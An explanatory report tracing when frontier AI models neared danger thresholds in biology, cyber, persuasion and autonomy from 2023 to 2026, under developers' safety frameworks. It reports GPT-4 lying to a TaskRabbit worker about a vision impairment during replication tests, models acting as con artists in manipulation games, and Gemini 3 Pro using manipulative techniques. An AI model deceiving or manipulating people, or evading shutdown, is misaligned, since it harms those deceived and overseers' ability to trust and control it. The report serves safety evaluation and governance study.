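# The order in which frontier AI models neared danger thresholds in cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy, 2023 to 2026

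## What the danger thresholds are and who decides that a model is near one

OpenAI uses two danger levels, High and the more serious Critical. It first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025, meaning the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It first treated one as High for cyberattack, meaning it could seriously help attackers, in February 2026. In September 2026, it placed a model at Critical for cyberattack in *Path to Astra* (2026), and in November it placed another at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

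Each of these dates marks a decision the company made under its own published policy. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A flag is a published decision to treat a model as being at one of these thresholds. The order of the flags may differ from the order in which the abilities arrived, because a company may set a low threshold in one domain and a high one in another, or may have no threshold in a domain.

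OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, with first proposing policies of this kind. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since made rules about them. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy those rules. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework does (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident), but the High and Critical flags still come from the older document.

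In biology, which developers usually treat together with chemistry, the policies address the risk that a model gives a person without specialist training the help needed to make a weapon. In cyber, the risk is that a model finds software flaws and uses them to attack, on a scale or with a skill that few human attackers could match. Persuasion, which Google calls harmful manipulation, concerns models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour effectively enough to cause large-scale harm. Autonomy covers two abilities. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. AI research automation, which OpenAI calls self-improvement, is its ability to do or speed up the work of AI researchers. The biology and cyber thresholds depend largely on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the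 model than with the other tools available to them.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

A danger threshold is based on a scenario of harm. In the scenario for OpenAI's High threshold in biology, someone with a basic technical background tries to make a known type of biological weapon, and a model tells them what they could not have worked out alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes only scenarios severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or irreversible.

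These criteria determine which domains can produce a flag. When OpenAI applied them in April 2025, it kept biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement as "tracked" categories. It moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Autonomous replication became a research category, which staff study but which has no High or Critical thresholds. A model could therefore do very well on replication tests without being flagged, unless OpenAI first made replication a tracked category.

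Developers work out from the scenario the least that a model would have to be able to do for the harm to occur. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds as this minimum. Developers rely on proxies to test for it, because a direct test would mean letting a novice build the weapon. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and asks the model questions about each, including how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would also try to get around refusals. OpenAI decides before testing what score counts as a warning. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

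OpenAI notes that some proxy tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. In biology, for example, a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but a model that answers them all may still fail to help someone who struggles to handle the materials. This matters a good deal for when models are flagged, since a model can reach top scores on the available tests some time before anybody has shown that it is dangerous.

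Experts have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the test results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which can mean attacks on the model by human experts, studies in a real laboratory or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI describes the outcome as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, so no single score settles the matter. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

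A decision that the model is at the threshold triggers safeguards. Some make misuse harder for people who have access to the model. Others protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model with no restrictions. For example, the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 combine checks on who gets access, classifiers that read requests and answers as the model produces them, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for closing newly discovered ways around the rules. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

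### The levels in the three policies

OpenAI has used two levels, High and Critical, since April 2025, when it dropped "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

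The consequences of High are not the same in every domain. For biology, OpenAI prescribes security controls and, before outside release, protection against misuse. For cyber it adds protection against the model's own misbehaviour when many of its staff use the model internally. For AI self-improvement it lists security controls alone. A company that already has a model at High in biology or cyber must have those controls anyway, so on paper the self-improvement flag of November 2026 added little to what OpenAI already owed. (In practice, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI did step up its monitoring and its checks on the model's behaviour.)

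The 2025 text gives much less guidance for Critical. It tells OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside critic, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI had expected to revise the document before any model came near Critical, but it did not announce that it would extend the framework until August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By then it had already warned that one of its models might be at Critical. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

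Anthropic attached the levels in its policy to safeguards. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of security and deployment measures that the company must adopt when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. The thresholds it revised in March 2025 concern AI research and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3, in May 2025, its chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy had the final say. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and it now also publishes Risk Reports that estimate the combined danger from all its deployed models. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, has been able to request an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewers.

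Google calls a capability threshold a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. It has CCLs for weapons of mass destruction, cyber, harmful manipulation and AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the manipulation CCL in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for less extreme risks, in areas other than cyber and manipulation.

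Unlike the other policies, Google's has an alert threshold, a warning line below the CCL. Google sets it so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach the CCL unnoticed between two full assessments. After an alert, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response. The response may be new safeguards, but Google may also move the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the CCL. A Google alert is therefore a weaker claim than an OpenAI flag, and a count of "firsts" that treated them as equal would be misleading. If a model reaches a CCL, Google allows further development or deployment only if the model's weights are adequately secured, unless it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Google also has separate requirements for deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring. For the misuse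 CCLs, it requires these measures only for external release, while for AI research it also requires them for high-risk internal use.

Google and OpenAI can both consider what competitors have released. Google may consider whether similar models are already public with few protections, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. So the same level of ability could lead to different requirements in different years, even if the written policy stays the same.

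### Precautionary and confirmed flags

It is easier for the tests to show that a model is below a threshold than that it is over one, so a developer will sooner or later have a model that it can no longer show to be below. OpenAI reports that in such cases it has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. This is a precautionary flag. A flag is confirmed only when the developer concludes that the model meets the threshold. The developer's wording usually shows which kind of flag it means. OpenAI wrote that it "treated" its first High models in biology and cyber as being at that level, but that the model called Astra "meets" Critical.

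Astra received both kinds of flag, first precautionary and then confirmed. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. The confirmation came 25 days later, after experts had watched the model turn unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. Safeguards had begun with the precautionary flag, as intended. The two flags are different evidence of when the capability appeared, because a precautionary flag can come before the capability exists, and the developer may never find out how long before.

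Flagging a model as a precaution is burdensome, and a developer may look for ways to apply the safeguards without flagging the model. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of the company's thresholds for AI research. It conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the dangers of the model pursuing its own aims. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Under a strict rule of flagging any threshold that a developer cannot rule out, the same evidence might well have led to an earlier date for this threshold.

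A flag can also come late. Developers mostly make these decisions when they are about to release a model, and they publish them in the system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Google requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to matter. Months can pass between a model acquiring an ability in training and the publication of its system card. OpenAI's August 7 announcement was unusual because it concerned an unreleased model; the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. The self-improvement flag came with the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) dates to November 17, 2026. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first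 model it is "deploying externally" at that level, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

The tests change as companies flag more models as having reached a threshold. In the table of contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI lists evaluations for both High and Critical in biology, only for Critical in cyber, and only for High in self-improvement. Once a company has decided that its models are at High in a domain, it has little reason to keep measuring how far past that threshold they are, so later readers lose one way to check whether it flagged them at the right time.

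### The outside evaluators

No outside body can raise or block one of these flags. OpenAI brings in independent testers when it judges that a model warrants deeper study and when such testing is feasible. Their findings are only part of the evidence, but they are the main check on whether a developer's dates are plausible.

Two government bodies test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science and technology ministry, tests models from several developers, often before release, in domains that include cyber, biology and autonomy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections about the institute's work on the model's alignment and on how well humans can monitor its reasoning. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work with American developers, largely by voluntary agreement, and concentrates on risks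 to national security.

The others are private organisations with narrower specialities. METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by itself, based on how long they would take a skilled person, which makes it the main outside source on autonomy. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, writes tests of the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work with viruses. Irregular, a security company, tests models on hacking problems of graded difficulty, and developers have published its results in their system cards. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the general progress of models across many benchmarks, which helps researchers check whether a jump in one dangerous domain exceeded the overall trend.

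## 2023 to mid-2024: the first tests and the order that was expected

### GPT-4 and autonomous replication

METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals, ran its first well-known test of a frontier model before any developer had a policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4 to test for autonomous replication.

The team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it reason in writing, run code and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself more robust. They also tried tasks that a replicating model might face, such as phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring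 people through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. OpenAI reported in the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

OpenAI called these experiments preliminary and gave no success rates. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model for the tasks and never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The negative result therefore applies to somewhat weaker models than the one the public received.

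In a famous episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC Evals later explained in *The TaskRabbit example* that humans had been free to help the agent when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because the team wanted to explore abilities just out of the model's reach. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retelling, describes this human support as heavy. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person, but because of the human help it is poor evidence that the model could run an operation by itself. More than a year later, OpenAI's next flagship model still scored 0% in 100 trials of replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

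OpenAI also asked outside experts to try GPT-4 on weapons and hacking. The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that the model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It was also often vague or wrong, especially in long answers. The security experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft a convincing phishing email if it had background on the target, but it was poor at turning flaws into working attacks and worse than existing tools at finding new ones. These were expert impressions, with no control groups, but they suggested that models might help with biology and chemistry before they could help seriously with hacking.

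### Two controlled studies of biological threats

Saving a few hours of research does not necessarily produce a better plan for an attack. Two studies published in January 2024 tested whether chatbots improved such plans by comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran their test at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. The chatbots, which RAND did not name, dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

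Four biologists then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (*B*), and four security experts did the same for operational feasibility (*O*). RAND combined the two into a viability score, √(*B* × *O*), so that a plan with strong logistics but weak biology would still score low. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time.

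A real effect would have had to be about 1.4 points, or 40% of the average score of the internet-only teams, for this study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. The reported gap of −0.22 points has a t-value of −0.49, which implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, and with so few teams an effect must be roughly 3.1 standard errors to be detected that often. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the result rules out a very large benefit from these chatbots but not a modest one.

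The result also had practical causes. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The team members' skills seem to have mattered more than either chatbot. RAND added a team skilled at getting around a chatbot's refusals, and this team wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, and the plan also did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two further teams, whose members knew little about biology or chatbots, came last and third from last even though they had a chatbot.

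The judges in RAND's study rated none of the plans satisfactory, and participants did not have to do any laboratory work. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its results when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had studied only the planning.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was a larger study. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students each worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly instead of refusing. The graders did not know who had used the model.

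With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI found no evidence that people finished faster, which does not fit well with the hours its weapons experts had saved a year earlier.

None of these gains was statistically significant, but that depended on OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each task and each level of expertise. If all 50 possible comparisons count, each has to pass at 0.1%. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test at 5% would probably detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.1%, the difference would have to be nearer 1.2, which is very large for a study of this kind. In a footnote, OpenAI said that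 the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

The two null results are not equally reassuring. RAND's estimate was close to zero and slightly negative, with chatbots that were often unhelpful. OpenAI's estimates were positive for both groups, and larger for the people whose model did not refuse. OpenAI argued that the usual statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a test for danger a missed warning can do far more harm. It could not say whether the gain mattered, because nobody had worked out how much extra accuracy would be dangerous. RAND expressed much more concern in a later paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, but based its argument on historical cases and conversations with three models from 2024, so the paper does not show what a larger trial would have found.

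### Four domains tested on the same models

Neither biology study could show whether models were closer to a danger threshold in biology than in other areas. In January 2024 Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models in four other areas, and in March Mary Phuong and colleagues published the results as *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Tests for biological and chemical weapons were still in development. Google had separately asked experts to judge Gemini's answers to 50 hostile questions about biology, and concluded in *Gemini* (2023) that the models were unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

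In the persuasion tests, people chatted with a model that was trying to win their trust, mislead them or talk them into something against their own interest. *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril* (Listwan, 2024), a blogger's summary of the paper, describes persuasion as the most mature of the four abilities. The models moved people's beliefs towards wrong answers by about 10 percentage points, even though the experimenters had reminded participants that the model might lie. But the scores did not depend only on how capable a model was. The smaller Gemini Pro beat the larger Ultra on some tasks, and in one of them a model could do surprisingly well by repeating the same request.

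The cyber tests were hacking puzzles known as "capture the flag" challenges. Gemini could exploit simple flaws in websites and scan networks, but it struggled when an attack needed several steps. In the tests of self-proliferation, which this report calls autonomous replication, it could open email accounts and create Bitcoin addresses, but it was not close to completing most of the tasks. It did worst at self-reasoning, which means working out facts about itself and its surroundings and acting on them. Google found that the models generally missed opportunities to do this unless they got hints.

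DeepMind also tried to measure how much help a model would need to finish a task, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far a failing model got. For example, a human expert might choose the best of several actions that the model proposes. Choosing one of eight provides at most three bits of information (2³ = 8), and the total number of bits gives a score that can fall gradually as models improve. In the July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) hoped that researchers could use this score to predict when a model would pass.

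On these tests, persuasion was ahead, cyber came next and the two kinds of autonomy were behind. But persuasion was not improving the fastest. Between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two or three months apart, most scores rose by about 20%, but some of the persuasion scores rose by only 10%. A few weeks spent trying to get better results from the models then added roughly another 30%. Phuong also warned that none of the tests was hard enough to show that a model had become dangerous.

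### The order that developers and forecasters expected

The developers chose different domains to watch. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had thresholds for catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the main example, and for early signs of autonomy. OpenAI's, in December 2023, covered cyber, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biology, cyber and AI research, with separate biology thresholds for helping amateurs and helping experts. It left out persuasion, where Google's own models had just done best. Biology and autonomy were the only domains that all three policies explicitly covered from the start, and none included a prediction of which threshold a model would reach first.

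In late 2023, DeepMind hired eight superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, to estimate when AI systems would pass its tests. The dates below come from Listwan's summary.

| Domain | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An AI system solves all of DeepMind's hacking challenges | More likely than not by the end of 2025 |
| Self-proliferation | An AI system completes half of the tasks | More likely than not by the end of 2025, and over 75% likely before the end of 2026 |
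| Self-proliferation | AI systems complete the remaining tasks | Between 2026 and 2029 |
| Self-reasoning | An AI system completes half of the tasks | More likely than not in 2025 |

Listwan gives no date for persuasion, and biology was not among the tests. Someone reading all this in mid-2024 might reasonably have expected persuasion to cause concern first, cyber to follow around 2025, and full autonomous replication to come last. Biology would have been much harder to place, because it had no forecast and its two trials were inconclusive.

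However, these forecasts are a weak guide to the order of flags. Solving every puzzle in one set and solving half the tasks in another are not equally difficult, and neither is the same as reaching a policy threshold. The forecasters also gave dates for some of Google's critical capability levels. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong summarised these dates as "2025 or 2027" without saying which belonged to which domain. Google did not publish the levels until May 2024, so the forecasters presumably worked from an earlier draft.

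The forecasts for the end of 2025 can now be checked, although mostly against indirect evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models first completed expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require ten years of experience, while in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level ones. The cyber forecast therefore looks about right, but the report used different tasks from DeepMind's. On autonomy, the models the institute tested went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40%. The forecasters expected this sort of progress, but it does not show whether a model could do half of the self-proliferation tasks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows that Google's best model had reached none of the critical levels by June 2025, and the forecasts for 2027 cannot be checked yet.

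## Persuasion, 2024 to 2026: raised scores early, then removal from OpenAI's list

In its first published scores, in August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. This fit the expectation, reasonable in mid-2024, that persuasion would cause concern first. It was weak evidence, though, because Medium was a much lower level than the later High and Critical flags and was easier to reach in some domains than in others.

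### The first scale and the order of the Medium scores

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models in each domain as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower.

A Medium score therefore did not delay a model's release. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, points out that OpenAI had not committed to special precautions at Medium. At High, it would have had to add safeguards and show that they brought the risk back down before release. OpenAI still responded to Medium scores, for example by training its models to refuse some political persuasion tasks and by watching more closely for influence operations.

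OpenAI called its definitions speculative. The table shortens them and gives the first model to score Medium in each domain.

| Domain | Medium | High | First Medium score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | GPT-4o, August 2024 |
| Biological and other weapons | Gives experts meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets someone with basic training make a known weapon, or an expert develop a new one | o1-preview, September 2024 |
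| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | o3-mini, January 2025 |
| Cyber | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Develops valuable attacks on well-protected targets with no human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan by itself | deep research, February 2025 |

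The *GPT-4o System Card* is dated August 8, 2024, although the public could use GPT-4o in text from May. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page, and The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that it scored Low for cyber and autonomy. In the o3-mini system card of January 31, 2025, OpenAI (2025) called that model the first to reach Medium for autonomy. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated February 25, reported the first Medium for cyber. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, ran on an early version of the o3 model.

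The domains reached High in a different order than they reached Medium. Persuasion, the first domain at Medium, never reached High, because OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025. Biology was the second domain to reach Medium and the first to reach High. Autonomy reached Medium 25 days before cyber, but that gap means little because the dates depend on which product a company happens to launch first. Cyber reached High nine months before AI self-improvement, the only part of autonomy that OpenAI still tracks.

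The Medium scores also indicated different things. In biology, OpenAI judged that its models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. By the time of deep research, it thought several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have meant a High score.

o3-mini reached Medium for autonomy because of its coding. With OpenAI's own tools, it solved 61% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. But it reproduced none of the code changes that OpenAI had taken from its employees' work, perhaps because it kept trying to use a tool that did not exist. It seemed to succeed at some replication tasks, but OpenAI's staff read the records and found that it had left out major parts. The rating was therefore an early sign more of AI research automation than of autonomous replication.

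OpenAI defined Medium cyber risk by how much time a model saves an attacker, but measured it with hacking puzzles. Given ten attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional-level ones. Given 12 attempts, o3-mini solved 21% and deep research 47%. Deep research solved 70% when it could search the web, but it often found published hints or whole solutions. Once OpenAI excluded those attempts, web access gave it no clear advantage. OpenAI cautioned that a puzzle has one well-defined goal and a weakness the player knows is there, while a real attack requires long sequences of steps and avoiding detection.

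### How OpenAI tested persuasion

OpenAI set its persuasion thresholds for GPT-4o before running the experiments. It measured how much the model's articles and conversations changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the model's text had "marginally crossed" into Medium. If OpenAI counted any lead as a win, a model as persuasive as the professionals would have won about six comparisons, so GPT-4o was probably slightly less persuasive than they were. It still reached Medium because that level required only the persuasiveness of typical human writing.

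OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice Low for persuasion risk. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured changes in which party they would support. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. Very little of the effect remained a week later, when it was 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips.

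OpenAI tested its later models using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of the replies from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen reply by the model would score higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile.

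GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI said that clearly superhuman persuasion would be well above the 95th. The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed and were not the people who had asked to have their views changed, so a model could score very well and still have little effect on anyone's beliefs. The test also could not show whether a model had reached High, because writing a better reply than most Reddit users does not show that a model can change opinion across a country.

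OpenAI also had its models play two games against GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from a character who has $100. In MakeMeSay, it has to get the other player to use a secret codeword without suspecting anything.

A version of o3-mini without the usual safety training got a payment in 79% of the MakeMePay conversations, though it collected 9% of the money available. It won 73% of the MakeMeSay codeword games, and OpenAI said success seemed to correlate with a model's intelligence. A month later, deep research, which was much better at hacking puzzles, got a payment in 36% of conversations and won 24% of the MakeMeSay games, fewer than GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that deep research did not refuse these tasks, so refusals do not explain the low scores. DeepMind's persuasion results for Gemini in early 2024 had been similarly irregular.

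Persuasion scores on these tests hardly moved between August 2024 and February 2025, while the hacking scores rose steeply. Persuasion had reached Medium first but showed little sign of approaching High.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the deep research system card, OpenAI said it was already reconsidering how it tested persuasion, because the danger depends on whether someone can tailor content to each reader, distribute it widely and keep presenting it over time, as well as on how well the model writes. The influence operations that OpenAI had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and none of its tests measured either. OpenAI also said that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, and that a propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper model.

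Seven weeks later OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher there, told Axios (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025) that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

Persuasion does look weak on at least two of OpenAI's five criteria. OpenAI had just explained why its measurements missed much of the problem. The harm is also rarely immediate or irreversible, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who made a similar case. He thought it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service, because it was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous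 than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Other people Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, argued that persuasion may be an existential danger to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about developers lowering the priority of a risk just as their models seemed to be approaching it. Meanwhile, some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft code of practice that made tests for disinformation voluntary.

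Radsch and Etzioni described real harms, but mostly not the kind the framework is meant for. The objection in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is harder to answer, because he started from OpenAI's own definitions. Under the first framework, a model at Critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with such a model even with preparation, and that OpenAI should not leave even High-level persuasion to others. He accepted that ordinary persuasion, at the Medium level, belonged outside the framework. But he thought the purpose of a preparedness framework was to track risks long before they become problems.

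A model at the old Critical level would very likely be a severe risk. OpenAI could have kept that level and dropped the tests that were poor measures of it. It could also have made persuasion a research category, as it did with autonomous replication, which had no mature threat model either. The new research categories did include parts of persuasion. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy included successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving help or access, and its category for models that undermine safeguards included deception. But OpenAI no longer had a level of persuasion that would require stronger safeguards.

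OpenAI now relies partly on catching misuse as it happens. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement described a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. OpenAI estimated that it involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The investigation revealed much about how such campaigns work, but the campaigners appear to have gone ahead with an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. They also ran AI models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor or block their use. The number of staff involved is still some evidence for OpenAI's view that propagandists need more than persuasive text.

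### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. This is a much higher bar than OpenAI's Medium, which a model could reach by matching a human writer. Google called the level exploratory and said it might change.

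Google DeepMind published its first results under this threshold in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. 421 of them talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google DeepMind asked everyone for their opinion before and afterwards, and checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

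Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and neither came near the alert threshold. In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help someone decide, but had no evidence that this made it more effective.

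The comparison between the two models could easily have missed a small improvement. If 421 people talked to each model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Larger experiments suggest that progress in persuasion from one model to the next may well be smaller than that.

### What independent experiments found

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more strongly with it after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such facts (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If two debaters were otherwise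 evenly matched, that increase would give one of them a 64% chance of being the more persuasive. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

An early version of this study came out in March 2024, five months before OpenAI first scored a model Medium for persuasion. GPT-4, released in 2023, could therefore already match ordinary people in a debate. That ability is close to OpenAI's definition of Medium, so models may well have reached that level before OpenAI's scores showed it.

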